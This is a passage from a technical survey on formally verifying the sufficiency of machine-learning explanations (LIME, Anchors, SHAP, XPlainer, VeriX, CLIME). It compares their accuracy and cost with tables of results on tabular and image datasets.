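The 99% is also an average for individual rules, but an input has to obey all of them at once. If each of 1,964 rules is wrong for slightly under 1% of records, the average record breaks more than a dozen rules. This is only a rough indication, because the violations may be concentrated in a few unusual records, and datasets with many rules may have more accurate ones. Still, the check could exclude far more than 1% of real people, and they would be the unusual ones, whom a model is more likely to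 treat unexpectedly.

If the instance itself breaks a rule, an explanation that includes all the features in that rule passes automatically, because no allowed input matches it. Yu and colleagues assume in their proofs that this does not happen.

A partial remedy is to report the rules that each explanation relies on. The program starts with all the rules and drops them one at a time, restoring a rule only if the explanation fails without it. Someone who sees that an explanation depends on the rule "men who are not in a family are separated" can reject both.

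### Recognising realistic inputs

Short rules work for census records, but nobody could write down a few rules that separate images of handwritten digits from all other images. A common alternative is to train a second model, a detector, to classify inputs as realistic or unrealistic, and to ignore any counterexample classified as unrealistic. In *Hard to Explain*, Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024) studied how much harder this makes it to find explanations.

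In their running example, a decision tree distinguishes images of 0 from images of 1. Some pixels may be enough to fix the prediction "0" among images of these two digits, but not if the remaining pixels can show part of a cat. A detector could exclude images that are not a 0 or a 1, but recognising every possible image of those digits may be much harder than telling them apart. The detector may therefore have to be a neural network even though the classifier is a simple tree.

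Adding a detector makes the explanation harder to compute. A program can quickly find a minimal sufficient set for a decision tree without one, but the problem is NP-hard when the detector is a neural network, so no known method is fast in every case. The table shows how a neural detector affects three tasks for two simple kinds of model. "Fast" means that the time needed grows only polynomially with problem size. Researchers believe that Σ₂ᴾ-complete problems are harder than NP-complete ones, and #P-complete problems harder still.

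| Task | Decision diagram | With neural detector | Linear classifier | With neural detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| find the smallest change that alters the prediction | fast | NP-complete | fast | NP-complete |
| find the smallest sufficient set | NP-complete | Σ₂ᴾ-complete | fast | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |
| count the counterexamples | fast | #P-complete | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Decision diagrams generalise decision trees. Even a simple classifier doesn't make explanations easy to check when a detector decides which inputs are realistic. Suppose the classifier gives "yes" for the instance and "no" for every other input. An explanation is then sufficient only if no other realistic input matches it, which depends only on the detector. Amir and colleagues use this idea to prove that explaining a model with a detector is at least as hard as explaining the detector.

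If the classifier is already a neural network, adding a neural detector does not put the problem in a harder complexity class. The classifier and detector can be combined into one network that gives the original prediction for every unrealistic input, and a sufficient set for this network is also sufficient for the classifier over realistic inputs. In these results, restricting explanations to realistic inputs therefore raises the complexity most for the simple models that people choose because they are easy to explain.

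These results describe the worst case, and the mined rules show that some restrictions add almost no overhead in practice. The accuracy of the restrictions is probably the bigger problem. A detector that wrongly rejects a realistic input hides a counterexample just as a false rule does, and is much harder to inspect than a rule about husbands. Amir and colleagues acknowledge that such a detector can only approximate the inputs of interest.

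### Checking only near the instance

Much of the work on neural networks checks only a neighbourhood of the instance, which avoids having to define realistic inputs. *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand* (2024) and *FAME* (2026) both define sufficiency this way.

On the zoo model, such a check would ignore a real animal and count an imaginary one if it allowed up to three feature changes. The toad, which is in the dataset, is a counterexample to the Anchors rule for the pit viper, but it differs from the snake in four features: legs, tail, venom and whether the animal is a predator. A pit viper with feathers differs from the real one in only one feature, and the model classes it as a bird.

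Closeness to the original is a poor test of whether a record like this is realistic, because a record of an unmarried husband is still close to one of a married husband. It works better for photographs, because a photograph with slightly altered pixels still looks like a photograph. But even then the guarantee covers only images close to the original, not a different photograph that shares the fixed pixels.

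Logic researchers still mostly start from the whole feature space. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) defines sufficient sets this way and lists background knowledge among the extensions. A sufficient set found this way doesn't depend on anyone's opinion about which inputs can occur, and it stays sufficient if the population changes. But a failure over the whole feature space is harder to interpret, because the counterexample might be a real animal, such as a toad, or an impossible one, such as a feathered snake, and somebody has to check which.

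### What the methods promised

Defenders of the heuristic methods can accept all of the failure rates and still say that the methods did what they were designed to do. LIME is designed to fit a linear model that behaves like the original near the instance, saliency measures the effect of small changes, and Anchors allows up to one exception in twenty. A verifier can find one counterexample far from the instance even when all three methods work as designed.

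In his 2020 overview, Ignatiev grants that one can argue local explanations are only meant to be local, but he questions how useful they are to a human decision maker. Someone who reads the pit viper rule will want to know which other animals it covers.

Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022) point out in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* that methods like LIME sometimes don't specify the region in which their linear model is accurate, so it is unclear whether an explanation for one input applies to another. For this reason, they did not assess the sufficiency of LIME, SHAP or gradients. *DISCRET*, a 2024 paper on estimating treatment effects, uses their measure and also reports it only for methods that produce rules.

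This makes the defence convincing for LIME and saliency. A verifier that rejects LIME's top features refutes a common reading of the list that LIME's inventors did not propose. But if the list implies nothing about other inputs, nobody can use it to predict how the model will treat the next applicant. The defence is weaker for Anchors, because an if-then rule specifies which inputs it covers and anyone can check its precision.

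Joao Marques-Silva, a co-author of the 2019 tests, takes a much stricter view. In *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, an invited talk at a knowledge representation conference in July 2026, he said that "Rigorous explainability with LIME/SHAP/Anchors is a myth". He warned against high-risk uses of SHAP and pointed to the many proposed uses of LIME and SHAP in medicine.

In *The Explanation Game* (2025), Marques-Silva, Huang and Letoffe argue that even exact SHAP scores can give the most weight to features that do not matter and none to features that are critical. This is Marques-Silva's main complaint about SHAP, and it goes beyond the lack of guarantees.

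This can happen in a model with two yes-or-no inputs. The model outputs 1 whenever the first input is 1. If the first input is 0, it outputs 0 when the second is 1 and 4 when the second is 0. For the instance (1, 1), the first input alone guarantees the output of 1. If all four input combinations are equally likely, the average output is 1.5. Revealing the first input before the second lowers the expected output by 0.5, and revealing it after the second raises it by 0.5, so its SHAP score, the average of these changes, is 0. The second input gets −0.5, even though it makes no difference once the first is known to be 1.

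A defender could reply that SHAP is right to give the first input a score of zero, because that input's effects on the average cancel out. The mistake is to read zero as "irrelevant". Marques-Silva, Huang and Letoffe blame the quantity that SHAP averages, which is the expected output, rather than Shapley values themselves, and *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) gives the same diagnosis. Their replacement gives a set of features the value 1 if it is sufficient and 0 if it isn't. In the small model, the first input then scores 1 and the second scores 0.

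Computing these corrected scores takes a very large number of sufficiency checks. Marques-Silva considers it unrealistic to run them against the model itself when the model is very complex, so his tool, nuSHAP, checks a sample such as the training data instead. A set of features passes if every sampled record that matches the input on those features also has the same prediction. Like Anchors, nuSHAP therefore does not guarantee that the set is sufficient over the whole feature space. A set also passes easily when few sampled records match it.

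He compared the feature rankings from nuSHAP and SHAP on eleven datasets, using a score that is 1 when the rankings agree and gives extra weight to the top places. The average agreement ranged from 0.84 on iris, a small dataset of flowers, to 0 on images of handwritten digits, and was below 0.5 on eight of the eleven. He concluded that SHAP's results are of very poor quality, which follows only if nuSHAP's ranking is correct. Otherwise, the comparison shows that the two tools measure different things, which their definitions already imply.

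### Measuring sufficiency on real inputs

Dasgupta and colleagues propose a less strict standard than sufficiency over all inputs. They measure precision over the distribution of inputs the model receives in practice, so an input such as an unmarried husband counts only as often as it occurs.

Sufficiency is paired with a measure called consistency, which considers only inputs that receive the same explanation. Suppose a method explains a model's "savannah" label for a photograph by the zebra in it. Consistency considers other photographs that the method also explains by a zebra, while sufficiency considers every photograph with a zebra in it, including one that the method explains by a baobab tree.

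To estimate sufficiency, they explain each record in a sample. For each explanation, they find the other records it applies to and count how many have the same prediction, then average the results. This needs no solver and no access to the inside of the model.

One of the paper's examples uses boosted trees trained on the adult data, which predict a low income for a 38-year-old man who works in farming. With its precision threshold at 0.5, Anchors returned a rule that 7,438 test records satisfy, and the model predicted a low income for 7,049 of them (95%). At the usual threshold of 0.95, Anchors returned a narrower rule that 1,690 records satisfy, and the model predicted a low income for 1,655 of them (98%).

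The narrower rule meets Anchors' guarantee, but it is not sufficient for the prediction, because 35 records satisfy it and get a different one. These counterexamples are real entries in the census data, so nobody can dismiss them as impossible.

The estimates become unreliable when explanations are rarely repeated. Dasgupta and colleagues trained a linear model to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and compared four ways of highlighting words. Highlighting the word with the largest weight scored 0.71 for sufficiency, Anchors scored 0.61, and always highlighting the first word scored 0.48. Highlighting every word has a true sufficiency of 1 but scored 0, because no explanation applied to a second review and the estimate counts such cases as failures.

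Even for a decision tree with perfect explanations, it took 4,300 records for the estimated sufficiency to reach 0.9 when the tree had 2,048 leaves. There is also a proof that if every explanation is different, no finite sample can distinguish a method whose true sufficiency is 1 from one whose true sufficiency is 0.5.

The result also depends on the population. When they split the adult records into two groups with different shares of high earners, Anchors had the highest consistency in one group (0.934) and SHAP in the other (0.885). They compare this to an animal recogniser whose explanations ignore marsupials, which may be acceptable in North America but not in Australia. They advise measuring an explanation method on the population it will serve before using it in practice.

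## Can a verifier repair or trim a heuristic explanation?

The solver that rejects an explanation can also find one that passes. XPlainer, the program that Ignatiev and colleagues wrote for their 2019 tests, trims redundant explanations and repairs insufficient ones. In both cases, it drops features one at a time and restores any whose removal lets the solver find a counterexample, as in the bear example. Trimming and repair start from different sets of features and try the features in different orders.

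### Trimming a redundant explanation

Trimming starts from the heuristic explanation. Our loan applicant has a guarantor and applies to the lender that also approves anyone who has one. Her explanation lists the guarantor, the income and the debt. XPlainer ends with {income, debt} if it tries to drop the guarantor first, and with {guarantor} if it tries to drop income first.

XPlainer needs only one pass through the list. Suppose the solver finds that debt has to stay, because someone who matches the other remaining features is refused. That person remains a counterexample as XPlainer drops more features, so it never has to try debt again. An explanation with n features therefore takes n queries. In the 2019 tests, the average trimming time ranged from 0.07 seconds for the lending dataset to 1.89 seconds for german. Finding the smallest sufficient set inside the explanation took between 0.10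 and 7.14 seconds.

LIME's weights could help choose the order in which to drop features. LIME ranks the guarantor first for this applicant, so a tester who drops the lowest-weighted features first would end with {guarantor}, the smallest set.

### Repairing the pit viper rule

An insufficient explanation needs more features, so repair has to start from a larger set. XPlainer starts from all of the instance's features, which together are always sufficient. It first tries to remove the features outside the heuristic explanation, then those inside it. This order removes most of the alternatives to the heuristic's features before those features are tested, so they are more likely to be indispensable and therefore kept.

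The pit viper has 17 features, and the Anchors rule ("no hair, no milk, no teeth, no fins") covers four of them. XPlainer therefore tries removing the other 13 first. It drops eight of these, such as whether the animal lays eggs, because no tree in the zoo model tests them.

Of the other five, "no feathers", the backbone and the zero legs have to stay, because the model would class a pit viper with feathers as a bird, one without a backbone as an invertebrate, and one with six legs as a bug. As the tree scores showed, either venom or the tail can go, but not both. If XPlainer tries venom first, it drops venom and then has to keep the tail.

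Finally, XPlainer tries removing each of the four conditions from the Anchors rule. It drops hair and teeth, because the model does not use them, and keeps milk and fins. The repaired rule is "no feathers, no milk, backbone, no fins, no legs, tail", the same repair that Ignatiev and colleagues report.

If XPlainer had tried removing the tail before venom, the rule would have ended with "venomous" instead of "tail". The published rule probably has the tail because the dataset lists venom first. A reader who sees only that rule can't tell that column order may have decided it.

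### Why the closest repair is hard to find

Ignatiev and colleagues would prefer a repair that changes the original explanation as little as possible, but their procedure does not guarantee one. Suppose a heuristic gives {income} as the explanation for why the applicant with a guarantor was approved. This is insufficient, and the closest repair adds only debt. XPlainer finds this repair if it tries to remove the guarantor first. If it tries debt first, it removes debt, has to keep the guarantor, and removes employment. It then removes income too, because income is unnecessary when the guarantor is kept. The result is {guarantor}, which takes two changes, adding the guarantor and dropping income.

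A verifier can check whether a set of features is sufficient with one query, but showing that it is the closest repair means ruling out every closer set. The german dataset has 21 features, so 82,160 sets are within six changes of a given explanation, counting the explanation itself. A repair with seven changes is the closest only if none of those sets is sufficient. A single counterexample can rule out many sets at once, but the number of solver calls can still grow very quickly. Ignatiev and colleagues point out that related problems are known to be Σ₂ᴾ-hard, as is finding the smallest sufficient set. Their procedure needs only 21 queries for german.

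For the pit viper, it happens to find a closest minimal set. There are only two minimal sets, one with the tail and one with venom, and each differs from the Anchors rule in six features. A user who doesn't mind redundancy could keep all four Anchors conditions and add the missing four. This takes four changes instead of six, but two of the resulting eight conditions have no effect on the prediction.

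### What a repair costs and what it keeps

The table gives the average number of features in the explanations and the average repair time. XPlainer repaired the Anchors rules that were insufficient and trimmed those that were sufficient, and the average number of features covers both groups. The number in brackets is the total number of features.

| Dataset | Anchors rule | Minimal set | Smallest set | Seconds to repair, minimal | Seconds to repair, smallest |
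|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult (12) | 2.8 | 4.2 | 3.9 | 0.41 | 1.58 |
| lending (9) | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| recidivism (15) | 3.3 | 6.0 | 5.5 | 0.29 | 1.18 |
| compas (11) | 2.2 | 4.4 | 3.6 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| german (21) | 2.2 | 9.0 | 6.3 | 8.26 | 63.02 |

On four of the datasets, repairing an explanation took less than half a second, about as long as LIME or Anchors needed to produce one. On the german dataset, repair took 8.26 seconds, about 20 times as long as Anchors took to find its rule, and finding a smallest set took over a minute.

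The repaired explanations are also longer. Ignatiev and colleagues still consider them short enough to interpret, since they contain 15% to 50% of the features on average. But a rule with nine conditions is much harder to keep in mind than one with two, and short rules are part of the appeal of Anchors.

The longer results are doubtful as repairs of the original. On german, even if every feature of the Anchors rule survived, at least three quarters of the features in the average repaired set must be new. Ignatiev and colleagues do not report how many survived.

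Anchors had no influence on the pit viper rule, even though that rule contains half of the Anchors rule. The model would class a pit viper with milk as a mammal and one with fins as a fish, so every sufficient set includes "no milk" and "no fins". XPlainer would have included both without the Anchors rule. Ignatiev and colleagues say that when XPlainer searches for a smallest set, "repair" means computing the explanation from scratch.

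The solver provides all the evidence that a repaired explanation is sufficient. The heuristic explanation affects only which sufficient set the user gets, and sometimes it doesn't affect that either. Someone who can run the solver could therefore ignore the heuristic explanation, unless it helps to find a short set or to find one faster.

### Using LIME to order the queries

Bassan and Katz rank the pixels of an image by their LIME weights, then try to free them one at a time, starting with the least important. A bad ranking can make the explanation longer but not wrong, because they remove a pixel only if the verifier proves that the remaining ones still fix the prediction.

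Their program also calculates how far the explanation could be from the smallest possible one. It looks for single features that can change the prediction on their own, which belong to every sufficient set. It then looks for pairs of other features that can change the prediction together. Every sufficient set includes at least one feature from each pair, since otherwise both could vary. This gives a lower bound:

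size of smallest set ≥ (features that change the prediction alone) + (fewest features that include one from every pair).

For the pit viper, feathers, milk, backbone, fins and legs can each change the prediction alone, so a sufficient set must include all five. Among the other features, the only pair that can change it together is venom and tail, so the set must also include at least one of those. No sufficient set therefore has fewer than six features, and the repaired rule, which has six, is as short as possible. For larger models, the size of the explanation rarely matches the lower bound, but their ratio still limits how much longer than necessary the explanation can be. For example, an explanation with seven features and a lower bound of five is at most 1.4 times the minimum length.

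These searches take little compute at first, because the verifier has only one or two free features to consider. They also save work in the main search, which can skip any feature that has to stay. If the main search frees one member of a pair, it must keep the other.

Bassan and Katz add two more shortcuts, one of which is a binary search. If LIME's ranking is good, the verifier can free a long run of unimportant pixels before it reaches one that has to stay. The program finds that pixel by freeing many pixels in one query and halving the range each time, which takes about ten queries for 784 pixels instead of hundreds. If the ranking is poor, the pixels that have to stay are scattered through the list, and the program has to repeat the search for each of them.

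The other shortcut reuses counterexamples. When the verifier finds an image that changes the prediction, the program sets the freed pixels to their values in that image. It then checks whether varying one more pixel also changes the prediction. If so, that pixel has to stay in the explanation. These queries are fast because almost every pixel is fixed.

They tested the program on two networks, one for MNIST and one for Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. Each network has two hidden layers, of 30 and 10 neurons. For each, they chose the 100 images the network was least confident about, partly because such images tend to have larger explanations. They used Marabou as the verifier, with a limit of one hour per image, and let the free pixels take any value.

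For comparison, they reimplemented the 2018 method of Ignatiev and colleagues, which tries to remove one feature per query, and gave it the same LIME ranking. On MNIST, the new program determined whether to keep or remove 40.4% more pixels within the one-hour limit, and its explanations were 9.7% smaller, but it finished only 16% of the images. The explanations for the other images are still sufficient, because the program proved every removal it made, but they may include pixels it never tested. On average, the MNIST explanations were at most 1.61 times as large as the smallest possible ones.

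The search was much faster when the program freed or fixed a whole patch of pixels at a time. It finished every MNIST image, taking 115 seconds on average instead of 3,264. But a patch has to stay if even one of its pixels matters, so the explanations were up to 5.13 times as large as the smallest set of pixels. Bassan and Katz argue, based on looking at examples, that patches are still easier for people to understand.

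They decided that comparing their explanations with LIME's would not be meaningful, because LIME and similar methods were very fast and very often wrong. They give no figures for this. They also did not test LIME's ranking against a random one, so their results don't show how much LIME contributed.

### Ranking pixels by their effect on the network

Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022), in *VeriX*, tested their pixel ranking against random orders. To rank the pixels, VeriX changes one at a time, either setting it to zero or inverting its brightness, and records how much the network's confidence in the predicted class falls. It then tries to free the pixels in order, from the smallest fall to the largest.

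Unlike Bassan and Katz's program, VeriX lets each free pixel change by at most ε. Marabou checks the pixels in turn, and whenever one has to stay in the explanation, VeriX saves the counterexample. The user therefore gets an altered image for every pixel in the explanation, showing how the prediction could change if that pixel were free.

The MNIST network had two hidden layers of 10 neurons each and was 92% accurate. A convolutional network for the ten most common signs in GTSRB, a set of traffic sign photographs, was 94% accurate. The researchers set ε to 5% of the brightness range for MNIST and 0.5% for the signs. The table gives the average number of pixels in an explanation and time in seconds.

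| Method | MNIST, pixels | MNIST, seconds | Signs, pixels | Signs, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriX, ranked order | 180.6 | 174.77 | 357.0 | 853.91 |
| VeriX, random order | 294.2 | 157.47 | 383.5 | 814.18 |
| Anchors | 494.9 | 13.46 | 557.7 | 26.15 |
| LIME | 432.8 | 9.03 | 452.9 | 7.85 |

The ranking produced MNIST explanations 39% smaller than those from a random order, but it took 11% more time. The sign explanations were only 7% smaller. Wu and colleagues also tried 100 random orders on each of ten MNIST images, and the ranked order almost always gave a smaller set.

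The comparison with Anchors and LIME is less informative because VeriX's sets only have to withstand small changes to the other pixels. A change of 0.5% is little more than one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. Allowing larger changes would force VeriX to keep more pixels, and allowing only smaller ones can make the explanation empty, as happened for an image of a zero when ε was 1%.

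Anchors and LIME also look unusually bad here. The Anchors explanations covered 63% of each MNIST image, while those in the SST experiments covered about 9%. The two studies used different networks and probably divided the images into patches differently.

Wu and colleagues also tested Anchors explanations by keeping the pixels of each explanation and replacing the rest of the image with parts of other images from the same dataset. An explanation counted as robust only if the prediction stayed the same for every replacement.

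| Replacements per explanation | 10 | 100 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, robust | 85% | 52% | 40% | 37% |
| Signs, robust | 72% | 23% | 16% | 15% |

In one counterexample, a network that recognised a "keep right" sign classified the same pixels on a new background as "yield" with 99.92% confidence. Most of the Anchors explanations had at least one counterexample.

Despite the falling percentages, the Anchors explanations did considerably better than their precision threshold of 0.95 requires. A rule with a precision of exactly 0.95 would survive 10 random replacements about 60% of the time and 100 replacements only 0.6% of the time. VeriX's own explanations score 100% in the same comparison, but that figure rests on Marabou's proofs, which cover changes of up to ε and not the much larger change of replacing the whole background.

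VeriX's explanations often include black background pixels as well as the white strokes of a digit. To predict "2", the network has to rule out "0" and "3", which it can do only by checking that certain pixels are not white. A method that picks out the most prominent patches is likely to miss these pixels because they look empty.

The same procedure works when a network predicts a number instead of a class. Wu and colleagues applied it to a network that estimates a taxiing aircraft's distance from the centre line using images from a camera on the wing. Here, a set of pixels is sufficient if the estimate stays within a chosen margin however the other pixels vary within ε. The explanations followed the taxiway lines but also included an empty area in the lower middle of the picture, apparently because the estimate depends on whether the centre line appears there.

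A later version, VeriX+, appeared in *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024), which reports smaller explanations and shorter computing times.

### Giving LIME better samples

Solvers can also improve a heuristic explanation without proving that it is sufficient. *Constraint-Driven Explanations for Black Box ML Models* (Shrotri, Narodytska and colleagues, 2022) presents CLIME, a program that lets the user write logical rules describing which inputs matter. CLIME uses a solver to sample almost evenly from the inputs that obey the rules, then fits a linear model as LIME does. It only needs to run the classifier, so it works for models that cannot be written as constraints.

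CLIME also estimates fidelity, the share of allowed inputs for which the linear model and the classifier predict the same class. The user chooses a margin of error and a confidence level, and CLIME draws enough samples to meet them. CLIME stops early if the fidelity is clearly below a minimum the user sets.

The same estimator can measure the precision of Anchors rules. Shrotri and colleagues ran it on 150 formulas from the earlier counting study by Narodytska and colleagues. On average, it was 7.5 times as fast as ApproxMC, with the same guarantee.

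One experiment used a bank's records to train ten random forests, which are ensembles of decision trees that vote, to predict which clients would open a term deposit. Without rules, the average fidelity was 0.90. Adding rules that exclude impossible records, for example by requiring students to be unmarried and under 35, left it almost unchanged at 0.89. It rose to 0.98 when the samples were also restricted to clients the bank had never contacted before.

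The rules also changed the explanations. Without them, the top features often included the number of earlier contacts, the time since the last one and its outcome, which are the same for every client the bank has never contacted. None of these appeared with the rules.

On the adult data, fidelity was only 0.68 for men without a college degree. It rose to 0.98 when Shrotri and colleagues also required that capital gains and losses be unknown. They conclude that users can be confident the explanations are reliable.

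That conclusion is too strong, because high fidelity can be easy to reach in a narrow region. If a forest predicts a low income for 98% of the people in the region, a linear model that always predicts a low income has a fidelity of 0.98 and explains nothing. Shrotri and colleagues do not report how often the forest makes each prediction in the region. High fidelity also does not make the top features sufficient, since the linear model may need all of its features to agree with the forest.

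Better samples can still expose a problem that LIME misses. Other researchers had designed a classifier that uses race to classify realistic inputs and an irrelevant feature to classify inputs that look like LIME's artificial samples. On recidivism data, LIME ranked the irrelevant feature first in all 200 explanations. CLIME sampled only inputs that differ in at most two features from real records similar to the instance. The classifier could no longer distinguish these samples from real records, and race came first in 60% of the explanations.

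*Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a survey of LIME variants, describes later sampling methods that choose samples where the model is uncertain, estimate how many samples a stable explanation needs, or use a language model's attention weights to narrow the search.

*Learning Model Agnostic Explanations via Constraint Programming* (Koriche, Lagniez and colleagues, 2024) uses a constraint solver to search for a small set of features that together determine the prediction. The method treats the model as a black box, so the solver has no description of the model from which to prove that the set is sufficient for every input.

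### Repairing towards cases the user knows

A solver can look for a sufficient set that fits examples the user already understands, instead of staying close to a heuristic explanation. In *On the Computation of Example-Based Abductive Explanations for Random Forests*, Audemard, Lagniez and colleagues (2024) ask the user for reference cases whose correct class the user is sure of. The explanation must be sufficient and apply to at least k reference cases of the predicted class and to none from other classes.

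The solver uses one query to find a set of features that covers the right reference cases, and another to check whether the set is sufficient for the forest. If it isn't, the solver tries a different set, until one passes or none are left. Audemard and colleagues found this efficient in practice for random forests, although deciding whether such an explanation exists is Σ₂ᴾ-complete in general.

The last requirement can hide what matters most to an auditor, the cases where the model and the user disagree. Suppose a loan officer's reference cases include a man with a guarantor but low income, high debt and short employment, whom she would refuse. Because {guarantor} applies to him, the method rejects it as an explanation for our applicant and may return {income, debt} instead. But {guarantor} is sufficient, so the model approves this man against the officer's judgement. The same happens with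 any sufficient explanation that applies to a reference case of the other class.

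## How large a model can be checked, and can the checker be trusted?

Verifiers can explain a model of census or credit data in seconds, but they can take hours on a network that classifies small photographs. The time depends on how hard each sufficiency check is and how many checks an explanation needs.

For a ReLU network, a single check is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. A counterexample is easy to confirm, but proving that none exists can mean working through a huge number of the neurons' on/off combinations. In *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, Wurm (2026) explains this difficulty by turning any logical formula with n variables and m conditions into a ReLU network of 4n + 2m + 1 neurons that outputs the number of conditions its input satisfies. Proving that this output never reaches m amounts to proving that the formula has no solution,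 a problem with no known fast method.

Finding a minimal set takes about one check per input feature, because the verifier must test whether the prediction stays the same when each feature is no longer held fixed. Bassan and Katz's binary search needs fewer checks only when its feature ranking is good.

*From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) shows that, within a neighbourhood, each of these checks is a robustness query, which tests whether a small change to an input can alter the prediction. Neural network verifiers already answer such queries, so explanations take less computation whenever robustness queries do.

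### What verifiers have handled so far

The table gives the average time for one minimal sufficient set in four studies described earlier: the 2019 tests, the study of 62 datasets by Yu and colleagues, Bassan and Katz's program, and VeriX.

| Model | Values allowed for the free features | Time |
|---|---|---|
| decision lists | any | 0.002 s |
| boosted trees, 25 per class | any | 0.08 s |
| boosted trees, 50 per class | any | 0.12 to 8.26 s |
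| small binarized networks | any | 0.2 s |
| ReLU network, 20 hidden neurons, digits | within 5% of the brightness range | 175 s |
| ReLU network, 40 hidden neurons, digits | any | 3,264 s, with most images unfinished after an hour |
| convolutional network, traffic signs | within 0.5% of the brightness range | 854 s |

The datasets in the first four rows have at most a few dozen features, while a digit image has 784 pixels. This explains part of the difference in time, since the number of checks grows with the number of features.

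Tree models also become difficult when the user wants more than one explanation. *Formally Explaining Decision Tree Models with Answer Set Programming* (2026) compares PyXAI, a public program that explains tree models with a SAT solver, with a method based on answer set programming, a form of logic programming. One task was to find contrastive explanations, which are minimal sets of features whose change can alter the prediction. Both methods completed every task on single decision trees. On random forests, the answer set method always found one contrastive explanation, while PyXAI did so in 60.8% of cases before time ran out. PyXAI found all the contrastive explanations in 42.6% of cases, compared with only 6.4% for the answer set method.

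Progress in checking has been slowest for neural networks. Marques-Silva (2026), in *Trustable Explainable AI*, reports "no observable improvements" in computing minimal sufficient sets over the whole feature space since the first experiments, which he and his colleagues ran on networks with 15 or 20 hidden neurons.

Bassan and Katz's results mostly support Marques-Silva's claim of "no improvements". Their digit network had only about 24,000 parameters, yet most of the searches ran out of time. The claim is slightly too harsh, though, because they explained a network with ten output classes, while the first experiments only separated pairs of digits. Marques-Silva points to neighbourhood checks as the alternative that researchers have pursued.

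Language models are much harder to check, and none of the work described here proves a sufficient set for a large one. Wu and colleagues mention provable explanations for networks that process text in their description of Marabou 2.0, and *Explaining, Fast and Slow* discusses extending its method to language. The experiments on self-explaining networks included BERT, and those in the MAnchors paper included an 8-billion-parameter model, but the researchers tested both sets of explanations by sampling. The MAnchors model has more than 300,000 times as many parameters as Bassan and Katz's digit network.

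A model's architecture, as well as its size, affects whether it can be checked. Once the verifier fixes which neurons are on, a ReLU network is linear and the check reduces to linear inequalities. This doesn't work for language models, because they multiply together quantities that each depend on the input.

### Checking a smaller network first

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* speeds up the search by running most of the checks on a reduced version of the network. The method merges neurons that behave alike and tracks the error this introduces. For each class, the reduced network outputs a range that always contains the original network's score.

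A small example from the paper has three inputs between 0 and 1. For the instance (0, 1, 1), class 2 scores 46 and class 1 scores 15. If the second and third inputs are fixed and the first varies, the first two of the three hidden neurons stay between 3 and 5, and the third between 6 and 7. The score for class 1 then lies between 15 and 22 and the score for class 2 between 46 and 55, so the two fixed inputs are sufficient to guarantee the prediction of class 2.

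Merging the three hidden neurons gives a single neuron that ranges from 3 to 7. The class 1 score then lies between 12 and 28, and the class 2 score between 31 and 59. These ranges are wider than before but still don't overlap. They contain the original scores, so the two inputs are sufficient for the original network too.

With only the third input fixed, the merged network outputs 4 to 28 for class 1 and 17 to 59 for class 2. These ranges overlap, so the check fails, but the merging may have caused the failure. To find out, the program runs the original network on the input that seems to change the prediction. If the original network's prediction also changes, the feature has to stay in the explanation. If not, the program splits some of the merged neurons and tries again. Here, separating the third neuron from the other two shrinks the ranges to 8 to 22 and 37 to 55, which proves that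 the third input alone is sufficient.

If the program finishes, it reaches the same minimal set of features as the standard procedure on the original network. The user can also stop it early, and the current set is then still sufficient but may contain features the program has not tested. The table compares the two procedures on three image datasets. The middle columns give the average size of the explanation when a time limit stopped the search, and the last two give the average time without a limit.

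| Dataset | Time limit | Size, original network only | Size, smaller network first | Seconds, original network only | Seconds, smaller network first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 s | 408.7 | 204.4 | 208 | 122 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 s | 448.7 | 308.2 | 1,838 | 1,181 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 10,000 s | 502.4 | 230.6 | 23,504 | 10,235 |

The method cut running time by 41% on MNIST, 36% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on the traffic signs, because the program settled most features on heavily reduced networks. Explaining one traffic sign still took almost three hours on average, down from six and a half.

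Speedups of this size don't make much larger networks feasible in the worst case. Each neuron that the verifier's bounds can't settle as on or off may double the number of combinations it has to examine, so a program that runs twice as fast can handle only one more such neuron in the same time. Bounds usually settle many neurons, and better bounds help more than speed.

The same experiments test Anchors more strictly than the attack in the self-explaining network study did. Anchors' explanations survived that attack 97.51% of the time on MNIST and 86.47% on CIFAR-10, but in *Explaining, Fast and Slow* only 25% of them were sufficient on MNIST, 3% on CIFAR-10 and 17% on the traffic signs. For SIS, the other heuristic method, the figures were 22%, 0% and 6%.

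The studies used different networks, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but a gap this large suggests that attacks miss many counterexamples. The gap may also overstate the failures, because verifiers often use approximate bounds, which can leave them unable to prove that a sufficient set is sufficient.

### Reusing earlier work

A search for a minimal set sends the verifier hundreds of nearly identical queries about one network, and verifiers normally start each from scratch. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) changes Marabou so that it saves the combinations of neuron states it has ruled out and reuses them in later queries. If no input in one region can turn neuron 4 on while neuron 9 is off, the same holds for any smaller region inside it, so later queries there can skip that combination.

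They tested the improvement on three tasks. The first was to find how far each of 1,000 digit images can change before the prediction does, for a network with two layers of 256 neurons and about 270,000 parameters. The average time fell from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds, a speed-up of 1.35 times. Marabou finished 185 images within the time limit instead of 160, which still left more than four fifths unfinished. The second task, checking the safety of a controller for docking a spacecraft, went 1.92 times as fast.

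Reuse brought only a small gain on the third task, which was to find minimal sufficient sets for traffic signs with the free pixels allowed any value. Marabou had something to reuse for only 70 of 1,000 images, and for those the average explanation shrank from 848.5 to 844.2 features. After the first 20 seconds, the search reached small explanations slightly sooner.

This is because when Marabou fails to free a group of pixels, it fixes some of them again, so the next query covers a smaller region and can reuse earlier work. When it succeeds, it moves on to other pixels, and the next region isn't contained in the previous one, so the earlier work can't be reused. Elsaleh and colleagues also treat a query that runs out of time as a failure, which keeps the explanation sufficient but may leave unnecessary pixels in it.

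Wu and colleagues report that Marabou came second overall in the 2023 international competition for neural network verifiers, and first among those that run on CPUs. The limits above are therefore not due to an unusually weak tool.

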